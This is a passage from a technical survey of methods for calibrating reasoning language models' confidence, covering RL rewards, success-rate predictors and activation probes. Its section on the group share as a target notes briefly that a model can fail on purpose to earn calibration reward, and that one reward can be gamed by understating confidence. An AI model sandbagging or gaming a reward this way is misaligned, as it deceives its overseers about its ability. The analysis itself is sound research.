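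Reinforcement learning is still needed after the warm-up. In other domains, the warm-up alone cut ECE from 46.9 to 25.5 points but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. After both stages, ECE in those domains was still above 17 points.

### Rewards that favour caution

RLCR's reward penalises overstatement and understatement equally, because stating p when the true chance of being right is q lowers the expected reward by (p − q)². Tan and colleagues compared rewards that penalise the two errors differently, but whose expected value is still highest at p = q and which still favour the most likely answer. In the most cautious of these, a right answer earns p and a wrong one earns p + ln(1 − p). If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, both lower it by 0.04.

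The models tended to be more overconfident when trained with rewards that were lenient towards overstated confidence, although the shape of the penalty would make no difference to a perfect learner. Correctness-only training was the extreme case. The trend held in three small models, except when Qwen3 4B was trained on DeepMath-103K, where it often produced answers in an invalid format. On the easiest DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 33.1 per cent with the most cautious reward, compared with 53.1 per cent with correctness-only training, although in theory the cautious reward gives the model no reason to answer wrongly.

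RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee published in October 2026, asks the model to state its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer. Its reward is RLCR's reward minus a further penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the square of the reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee intend this to stop the model from being sure of an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

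The method checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. With the extra penalty, the model also maximizes its reward by understating its confidence in the answer. If both penalties had a weight of 1 and the answer had a 50% chance of being right, the model would do best by stating 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering confidence in general, which helps wherever models are overconfident.

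Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and other domains. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC and RLCR were about equally accurate. In other domains, ECE was 17 points for RL-ARC and 22 for RLCR, and AUROC was 0.69 and 0.66. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE in other domains was 16 points for RL-ARC and 20 for RLCR, but AUROC was 0.54 for both. For that model, the second confidence reduced overstatement but did not make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

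## Training a model to predict its own success rate

Counting agreement among many traces takes as much compute as answering the question many times. The training in the previous section needs only one response, but the model states its confidence after it has finished reasoning. Developers can instead train a model to estimate its success rate, the chance that a fresh attempt will be correct, from the question alone. This estimate takes less compute, and a system could use it to pass a hard question to a larger model, look something up or decline to answer before generating a long trace.

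### An early predictor

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict their own chance of answering a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and added a small output layer that takes the model's activations at the end of the question as input. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". They also tried having the model write its chance as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early tests.

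The predictor was very well calibrated on new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on. On other tasks it was often poorly calibrated and mostly too pessimistic. The table compares training on TriviaQA alone with training on every task in the table except GSM8K. AUROC here measures how well the prediction separates questions the model answers correctly more than half the time from the rest.

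| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

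The results on GSM8K are the most relevant to reasoning models, because the sampled answers included written reasoning and neither predictor had trained on the task. Training on a wider range of tasks made the predictor better at ranking GSM8K questions by its chance of success, but it went from underconfident to overconfident.

A model can also have a high success rate on a question without knowing how to answer it. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a model can get right about 75 per cent of the time by picking numbers at random.

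### One outcome per question is enough

Using 30 samples per question reduced noise in the labels, but the predictor's training target would have been the same on average with one sample. Log loss is linear in the label, so 20 copies of a question labelled 1 and ten labelled 0 give the same average loss as one copy labelled 2/3. With squared error, the average gradient is also the same.

Suppose the model states p before reasoning and its success rate on the question is q. One attempt gives an outcome y, which is 1 with probability q. As shown earlier, the expected squared error is

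(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the target is instead the share of N independent attempts that succeed, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N.

Expected squared error is lowest when the predicted success rate p equals the true rate q, whether the target is a single right-or-wrong outcome or the average of several attempts. Extra attempts shrink only the term that does not depend on p, so a single outcome is an unbiased target for the success rate.

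If the number of attempts is the main constraint, it is better to spread them over many questions. If a group of questions look alike to the model, and their success rates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best forecast for the whole group is 0.6. With 3,200 attempts, trying 3,200 questions once each estimates that average with a standard error of 0.009, while trying 100 questions 32 times each gives 0.031.

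In reinforcement learning, algorithms such as GRPO already sample a group of attempts at each question, so using the share that succeed as the target requires no extra sampling. This target also helps a good deal. Suppose the success rate is 0.6, one attempt states 0.6 and another states 0.9. If each attempt's own outcome is the target, the attempt that states 0.9 gets the higher reward whenever it succeeds, which is 60 per cent of the time. Stating 0.6 still gets a higher reward on average, but the model needs many comparisons to learn this. If the target is the share of 32 attempts that succeed, the attempt that states 0.6 gets the higher reward about 94 per cent of the time.

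### CALIBER's two confidences

In CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, the model states one confidence before its reasoning trace and another after its answer. Training samples 32 attempts at each question. Each attempt earns the sum of four equally weighted rewards:

- 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0;
- 1 if the response follows the required format, otherwise 0;
- 1 − (confidence before reasoning − share of the 32 attempts that are correct)²;
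- 1 − (confidence after the answer − this attempt's outcome)².

Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts succeed, a share of 0.625. An attempt that states 0.8, reasons to a wrong answer and then states 0.3 earns 0 + 1 + 0.97 + 0.91 = 2.88.

GRPO only compares attempts within a group, so the third reward has no effect if all 32 attempts state the same confidence before reasoning. The rewards tied to each attempt's outcome still vary widely. When Finlay and colleagues used all four rewards from the start, the early confidences collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They therefore used only the format reward and the early-confidence reward for the first 400 of 500 training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter model.

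The table compares CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, marked "lite", all trained from the same starting model with the same algorithm and 30,000 mathematics problems. Results are on 1,000 new problems of the same kind, with ECE in percentage points. CALIBER's figures cover only the confidence given after the answer. COREA is a 2026 method in which a small and a large model work together. The part on separate rewards below describes CoCA.

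| Method | Confidence stated | Target | 7B: ECE, Brier, AUROC | 30B: ECE, Brier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After the answer | Own outcome | 9.2, 0.142, 0.753 | 2.9, 0.110, 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After the answer | Group share | 7.9, 0.142, 0.793 | 3.9, 0.114, 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | After the answer | Average of the two | 5.9, 0.136, 0.780 | 2.7, 0.115, 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | Before reasoning | Group share | 7.0, 0.151, 0.681 | 2.3, 0.143, 0.508 |
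| CALIBER | Both | Group share before, own outcome after | 2.8, 0.130, 0.806 | 2.2, 0.115, 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model. For the larger one, most methods that state a confidence after the answer did about equally well. CALIBER's accuracy was 78.0 per cent for the smaller model and 81.7 for the larger, compared with 78.9 and 83.3 for correctness-only training. The researchers chose each method's checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on these same 1,000 problems, which probably makes all the methods look slightly better than they are.

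On GPQA and TriviaQA, CALIBER had the lowest ECE for both model sizes, between 2.5 and 11.1 points. On SimpleQA, where both models answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly, CALIBER's ECE was 29.6 points for the smaller model and 39.9 for the larger.

### How good the early confidence was

Finlay and colleagues report no calibration scores for the confidence that CALIBER states before reasoning, which is the model's forecast of its own success rate. They do report the average of this confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting those two averages by accuracy gives the overall averages below, in per cent.

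| Question set | 7B: accuracy | 7B: before | 7B: after | 30B: accuracy | 30B: before | 30B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 78 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 93 | 83 |
| GPQA | 38 | 52 | 43 | 58 | 89 | 59 |
| TriviaQA | 63 | 59 | 71 | 57 | 89 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 38 | 35 | 5 | 88 | 45 |

The smaller model's early confidence varied with question difficulty to some extent. The larger model's early confidence was nearly constant, at about 90 per cent both on questions it almost always got wrong and on questions it usually got right. It was also 11 points too high on the mathematics problems, the only kind the model had trained on.

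The larger model's later confidence was much better, so it learned to judge its answers but not to forecast its success. One possible reason is that its warm-up lasted 100 steps, compared with 400 for the smaller model.

### Is a single outcome the wrong target before reasoning?

The derivation above shows that the best early confidence is the same whether it is trained on the attempt's own outcome or on the group share, because the outcome's average is the success rate. The group share is only less noisy. This result conflicts with the view of Finlay and colleagues, who argue that a confidence's target should match what the model knows when it states the confidence. On their view, the attempt's own outcome is a mismatched target for the early confidence, because it is the result of one attempt and the confidence is an estimate about the question as a whole.

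That problem does arise in the opposite pairing, where the model states a probability after the answer but the target is the group share. The best probability to state is then almost the same for every attempt at a question, whatever the trace contains. In the earlier example of traces with and without a check, the model would state 0.6 after both kinds, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24 when 0.15 is possible.

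A test of CALIBER swapped its two targets. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version's ECE was slightly lower than CALIBER's for the smaller model (2.4 against 2.8 points) and much higher for the larger model (8.7 against 2.2). On GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, CALIBER had the lower ECE for both model sizes, by 3 to 23 points.

This doesn't show that a single outcome is a bad target before reasoning, since the swap changed both targets and the researchers scored only the confidence after the answer. Using the group share as the target after the answer could account for the whole difference. A direct test would change only the target before reasoning and score the confidence given at that point.

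COREA-lite uses the group share as its target after the answer, yet it had the best AUROC of any method on GPQA and TriviaQA at both sizes. The group share indicates which questions are hard, and over 500 training steps a model may learn more from a steady target that ignores the trace than from a noisy one with the right optimum.

The group share is a better target before reasoning mainly because the model gains less by failing on purpose. If the target is the attempt's own outcome, a model that states 0.1 can answer wrongly and earn nearly the full calibration reward. One deliberate failure moves the share of 32 attempts by only about 3 percentage points. CALIBER's reward for correct answers also discourages deliberate failure.

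### Confidence first, with separate rewards

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, developed CoCA, the method CoCA-lite is based on. (This Li group is different from the two in the section on token probabilities.) The model writes a single confidence before its answer, and the target is the share of correct attempts in the group. The confidence tokens receive only the reward for calibration and the answer tokens only the reward for correctness, so training doesn't reinforce a wrong answer for matching a low confidence.

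CoCA also standardises the two rewards separately within each group, so small differences between stated confidences still produce a full-sized training signal. CALIBER adds its rewards together without standardising them, which is why it needs the warm-up. CoCA-lite also omits the separate rewards, so its AUROC of 0.508 in the larger model is weak evidence against CoCA.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to predict their own success rate on mathematics problems. In the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 54 to 9 points on mathematics and from 66 to 14 on factual questions, which it had not been trained on. The models state their confidence in about ten tokens, at least 92 per cent fewer than methods that answer first use.

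A separate 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted the main model's success from the question, but its predictions clustered around 0.5 and separated easy from hard questions poorly. Small networks that took the main model's activations as input were better calibrated on mathematics but did not reliably keep this advantage on programming and factual questions.

### Learning agreement without an answer key

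All these methods require knowing which training answers are correct. A model can learn its agreement rate, the probability s that a second attempt gives the same answer, without an answer key. The argument about single outcomes applies here too, because comparing an answer with one second attempt gives an unbiased yes-or-no observation of s.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, build a predictor from such comparisons:

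1. On 200 questions, they sample a response and one or four further attempts, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from the model's activations at the end of the response whether another attempt will agree.
2. On another 200 questions, with one further attempt each, they use isotonic regression to turn that score into a calibrated probability of agreement.

In use, the method needs only one response. Unlike CoCA, it reads the finished trace, so it can't help decide whether to start reasoning. The table gives averages over 36 pairs of model and question set, covering nine reasoning models. ECE is in percentage points.

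| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 19.7 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 26.8 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Agreement predictor, one comparison per question | 8.3 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement predictor, four comparisons per question | 8.4 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Agreement measured on 100 samples | 9.0 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correctness | 5.1 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

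Using four comparisons instead of one improved the ranking slightly and left ECE unchanged. With 800 generated responses in total, the predictor was better calibrated than regressions that first estimated each question's agreement rate and used ten times as many responses.

Predicting agreement well is not the same as predicting correctness. Zollo and colleagues show that, among answers with the same confidence,

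|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|.

More unlabelled questions reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes. The agreement rate over 100 samples had an ECE of 3.7 points on mathematics but 14.4 points on factual questions, where the version trained on correctness had an ECE of 6.4 points.

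### Adding a few correct answers

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, combine both kinds of training. Their predictor, a LoRA adapter with a small output layer, takes only the question as input. They first train it on about 568,000 factual questions to predict agreement, the share of 20 samples that match the model's answer at temperature 0. They then train it on 1,000 questions with known answers to predict the share of samples that are correct. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on questions like those in training.

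| Method | Questions with known answers | Average of five sets | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement measured on 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.902 | 0.554 |
| Predictor trained on agreement | 0 | 0.712 | 0.862 | 0.544 |
| Predictor trained on correctness | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.762 |
| Predictor trained on agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.821 |
| Predictor trained on correctness | 567,647 | 0.862 | 0.890 | 0.840 |

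On TriviaQA, agreement already ranked the questions very well. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement ranked them hardly better than chance, which made the predictor weak there too. Training on 1,000 known answers fixed this. Rescaling the agreement rate could not have fixed it, because rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged.

Ni and colleagues also varied the number of samples per question. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.680 when measured on two samples and 0.736 when measured on 20. But predictors trained on two-sample targets did about as well as those trained on 20-sample targets. Their AUROCs were 0.707 and 0.712 after agreement training alone, and both were 0.844 after the full procedure. Noise in each target mattered little because the predictor averaged it out over hundreds of thousands of questions.

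These questions all have short factual answers. Agreement is probably harder to forecast when the answer depends on a long calculation, as Nakkiran and colleagues found when they trained LoRA adapters to predict a model's answers without reasoning.

### A distillation that failed and then half worked

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its expected success rate after its answer. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence between 5 and 95 per cent according to how many were correct. The targets therefore measure the success rate, not self-consistency as the title suggests, and require an answer key. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

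Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not train on mistakes. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target at or near 95 per cent. The AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the experiment stopped there, as the preregistered rule required.

Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions, including the 729 that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets randomly reassigned to questions reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format.

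The repaired model used only two confidence levels in practice. Answers marked 5 per cent were right 22.3 per cent of the time and answers marked 95 per cent were right 77.1 per cent of the time, which gives an ECE of about 18 points. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell by 7.5 points, from 57.2 to 49.7 per cent. The failed version had lost 7.6 points, so training on wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop. Ni and colleagues avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a separate predictor.

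Cacioli compares the AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and calls the difference a compression loss. But the ten-sample score counts correct answers, which requires the answer key, so no user could obtain it by sampling alone.

### Several answers in one response

A model can also list alternative answers instead of summarising them in one number. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train Qwen3-8B to write one trace, list three different answers and state a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. This trains the model to state the chance that each answer is correct, rather than how often it would give that answer.

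On a version of HotpotQA with some supporting texts missing, the right answer appeared in 27 per cent of the lists and 22 per cent of the sets of three separate responses from a model trained with RLCR. The list took 622 tokens and the three responses took 1,782.

Listing three answers instead of one had a mixed effect on calibration. On HotpotQA, the ECE of the top answer was 31 points for lists and 13 for single answers. Puri and colleagues found that the model tends to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer is usually missing from the list. On programming problems, the ECE was 37 points for lists and 53 for single answers. On medical diagnosis, where several answers can be right, both were within 2 points of perfect calibration, but the top answer was right 43 per cent of the time with lists and 55 per cent with single answers.

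### Asking an untrained model

Some models can forecast their success without special training. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to estimate its chance of solving a competition mathematics problem in one attempt. Its estimates separated solved from unsolved problems with an AUROC of 0.859. This is well above most other published results for stated confidence, but the model gave a usable estimate for only 329 of 423 problems.

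After answering, the model received the problem and its own final answer, without the trace, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Over 4,151 problems, the AUROC was 0.885 and the ECE was 8.5 points. The prompt also included details such as the problem's difficulty rating, which probably helped. The estimates made with and without the answer cover different sets of problems, so the small difference between them does not show that including the answer improved the forecast.

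The model attempted each problem once, at temperature 0, where it gets nearly the same result every time. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts that one result, not its success rate at the usual sampling temperature. A single attempt at the usual temperature would have given an unbiased estimate of that rate to check the forecast against.

Yang and colleagues used the early estimate to save computation. If the estimate was at least 70 per cent, the system kept the direct answer. Otherwise, it ran a longer procedure in which the model corrects itself. This solved 78.0 per cent of the test problems with an average of 45,000 tokens, compared with 78.5 per cent and 47,600 tokens when the system always ran the longer procedure. Although the estimate ranked problems well, using it saved only about 5 per cent of the tokens.

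## Measurements of internal activations

The forecasts in the previous section mostly came from models that had received extra training. A probe leaves the model unchanged. For each token a language model processes, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, that is often a few thousand entries long. A probe is a small classifier that reads such a list and predicts whether the model's answer is or will be correct. The simplest kind is logistic regression,

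p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each entry, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Researchers fit w and b with log loss on answers they have already marked right or wrong. The probe then needs only activations that the model computes anyway. These may still carry signs of doubt when the answer token has a probability near 1.

### Probes at the answers inside a trace

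A long reasoning trace often reaches several answers before the final one. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a probe could identify the correct ones from a model's activations. The researchers split the traces of six reasoning models wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of thought. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and compared it with the reference answer. The probe read the last layer's activations at the end of each piece.

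ECE ranged from 1 to 14 points across 24 pairs of model and question set. The researchers say all these errors were below 10 points, but their table lists 13 or 14 for three pairs. A low ECE did not always mean the confidences were useful. On KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles, about 21 per cent of the smallest model's intermediate answers were right. A constant confidence of 0.21 would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, which is better than the probe's 0.20.

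Calibration also transferred less well across datasets than ranking. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model built on Llama, a probe trained on older AIME problems had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 10 points on AIME 2025. A probe trained on KnowLogic ranked the same answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE was 31 points.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the next answer before the model had written it. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, accuracy was about 65 per cent a tenth of the way through a piece, 69 per cent halfway and 79 per cent at its peak near the answer. About 77 per cent of the answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probes at their peak. The other measures are therefore more informative. AUROC rose to 0.84 at the end of the piece. ECE was worst at the first paragraph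 and fell to its minimum of 3 points about 60 per cent of the way through, while the Brier score kept improving until the end.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe by stopping the model at the first answer it scored at 0.85 or higher. This saved 24 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6 per cent with full traces to 88.2 per cent. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about five points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but do not fully use this information. But a probe that only recognised easy problems would also beat a fixed stopping point, because it would stop early on those and let the model continue on the others.

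### Forecasts before the first token

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried to measure how difficult each question is for the model. Their probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates anything, so every attempt at a question gets the same forecast. One target was the success rate, estimated from 50 attempts per question for the smaller models and five for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and another was whether a vote among five attempts would be right.

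The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b at its three reasoning settings. The word-based baseline uses only which words the question contains. The first three rows average results across three mathematics sets, and the last two use problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition.

| | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote (%) | 86.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Probe's AUROC for the vote | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
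| Word baseline's AUROC | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe's rank correlation with success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Word baseline's rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The linear probe predicted success better than the words of the question did at every setting, but both became less useful as the model reasoned for longer. This may be because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome to be determined after the prompt. Noise may also contribute, since a success rate measured on five attempts is imprecise and few failures remain at 92 per cent accuracy. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76, but the network's rank correlation with the success rate was only 0.11, so it is unclear how much information the linear probe missed.

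Difficulty for the model also differed from difficulty for people. Probes predicted how hard students had found the AMC problems much better than they predicted the model's failures, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the students' difficulty ratings predicted those failures less well than the probe did. A system that weighed each model's predicted success against its cost matched gpt-oss-20b's high-effort accuracy on MATH at about 70 per cent lower cost.

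### How far difficulty alone can go

A probe trained on activations from the reasoning trace may pick up the same information as one trained on activations from the prompt alone. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had models answer 1,500 MATH problems once each, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. A probe on the activations after four reasoning tokens predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. David interprets this as a sign of early self-assessment.

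Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. A score based only on whether a problem was in the easy or hard half would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, though problems within each half still vary in difficulty.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this objection using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 mathematics problems. He predicted whether each attempt was correct from the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct, without using the question or the trace being scored. For 92 per cent of the problems, only one other attempt was available. The predictor's AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes. It reached 0.917 on 16,384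 samples from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 64 GPQA questions.

A user could not run this predictor, because it requires marked attempts at the same problem. Its purpose is to show how high difficulty alone can push the score. Bulut explains why by splitting the right–wrong pairs that AUROC compares into two kinds:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems,

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, λ is 0 and the result depends entirely on comparisons between problems. With a few attempts at each of many problems, λ is still close to 0. A score that depends only on the problem ties on every pair within a problem, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, however well it does overall. Low calibration error does not answer the objection either, because even a perfectly calibrated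 forecast may ignore the trace.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than features of the prompt, including the question's category, a difference within the noise. Hidden states did clearly improve predictions of whether a model would refuse or invent an answer, which is the model's own choice.

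### Comparing attempts at the same question

The two readings of a probe make different predictions about a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. If the probe reads only difficulty, it cannot tell them apart. If it reads the attempt, the right one should usually score higher. The test has five steps:

1. Sample many attempts per question and keep the questions with both right and wrong ones.
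2. Train the probe on other questions, so that it cannot memorise these.
3. Cut each trace before it states an answer, if the claim is that the probe can forecast the outcome.
4. Within each question, count the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right attempt scores higher, as Mallappa did for token scores.
5. Score the same pairs with a classifier that reads only the visible text, to see whether the activations add anything.

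*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) applied this pairwise measure to factual questions answered without reasoning. A probe that read each question with a candidate answer ranked pairs better than scores based on token probabilities in all three models tested, with an average relative improvement of 40 per cent. Activations can therefore help to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. But the probe read finished answers, so the result does not show that a probe can predict how a reasoning trace will end.

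Bulut applied the test to David's method, using 256 public samples from a 7-billion-parameter R1 model for each of 128 MATH problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied it to Ouro, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Its logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules, and the probe read only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

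| Study and model | Questions | Tokens read | AUROC across questions | Share of pairs ranked correctly within questions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, R1 version of Qwen 7B | MATH | 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.47–0.53) |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | Logic | 48 | 0.683 | 0.740 (0.64–0.83) |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT | GSM8K | 96 | 0.632 | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) |
| Kirin, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Logic | 32 | 0.653 | 0.57 (0.46–0.67) |

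Bulut's figure is a weighted average of the AUROCs for 22 problems with enough failures. It stayed at chance at all ten cut-offs up to 512 tokens. Bulut also trained a probe after subtracting each problem's average activations to remove the effect of difficulty, and its AUROC was at most 0.556. Three of the 22 problems showed a strong signal, and in two of them the successful attempts were four to six times as long as the failed ones.

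Kirin's logic result is the best evidence that a probe can detect something about the attempt itself. Difficulty again explained much of the score across questions. A baseline that combined token probabilities with facts such as proof depth had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the probe. Within questions, the baseline ranked only 52 per cent of the pairs correctly, while the probe ranked 74 per cent.

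However, a simple classifier of the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the pairs correctly, so the signal was also present in the text. In 78 per cent of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt committed to an answer first. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly but only 52 per cent of the rest. As with Bulut's short failures, it may be detecting attempts that rush to a conclusion. The result rests on 73 pairs from 43 questions, and Kirin treats the tests on GSM8K and the second model as unresolved, because their intervals include both chance and a useful effect.

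Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their own errors while expressing confidence. Their probe of Qwen2.5-3B's activations had an AUROC of 0.95 on finished traces and 0.79 after the first step, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only that step's text. But the activations also reflect the question, which the text classifier did not see, so the question's difficulty could explain the gap.

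Their own within-problem check gave a much weaker result. In four ordinary models, wrong traces scored on average 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for error, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. In an R1 model the difference was reversed, but with only 14 problems it could easily be due to chance.

A probe can help choose among attempts at the same problem only if it can distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones within that problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 attempts per problem from Qwen2.5-3B. The attempt the probe ranked highest was correct 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random attempt and 75 per cent for a majority vote. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's choice was no better than random.

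The objection has not been tested on Zhang and colleagues' probes. These probes read activations just after an answer, and a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers, so they may learn more from the reasoning path than a probe that reads four tokens. Bulut predicts that a question-based baseline and a within-problem test would substantially shrink Zhang and colleagues' results, but he ran neither on their data. He does not claim that activations never carry information about an attempt.

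### Which failures a probe misses

A model may answer wrongly because it almost never solves the problem or because that particular attempt went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases by restarting Qwen3 models from many points in each wrong trace and counting how often the continuations succeeded. They called a trace a capability gap if continuations almost never succeeded even from the start, and a near miss if success remained possible throughout. In the remaining traces, a particular step ended the chance of success.

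The probe read the whole trace, was well calibrated overall, and had an AUROC of 0.81 in both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. A classifier using eleven features of the visible text, such as how often the model checks its work, had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe for the larger model predicted success for 81 per cent of the traces that one step had ruined, a similar share of the capability gaps, and 47 per cent of the near misses.

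A probe that measured only difficulty would not produce this pattern, because capability gaps should then be the easiest failures to catch. But the pattern also depended on how the researchers trained the probe. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, gave ruined traces lower scores than near misses, while the first gave them higher scores. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the training labels alone may not explain the reversal. Until the cause is known, a low score from such a probe is a reason to distrust the answer, but it doesn't show whether another attempt would help.
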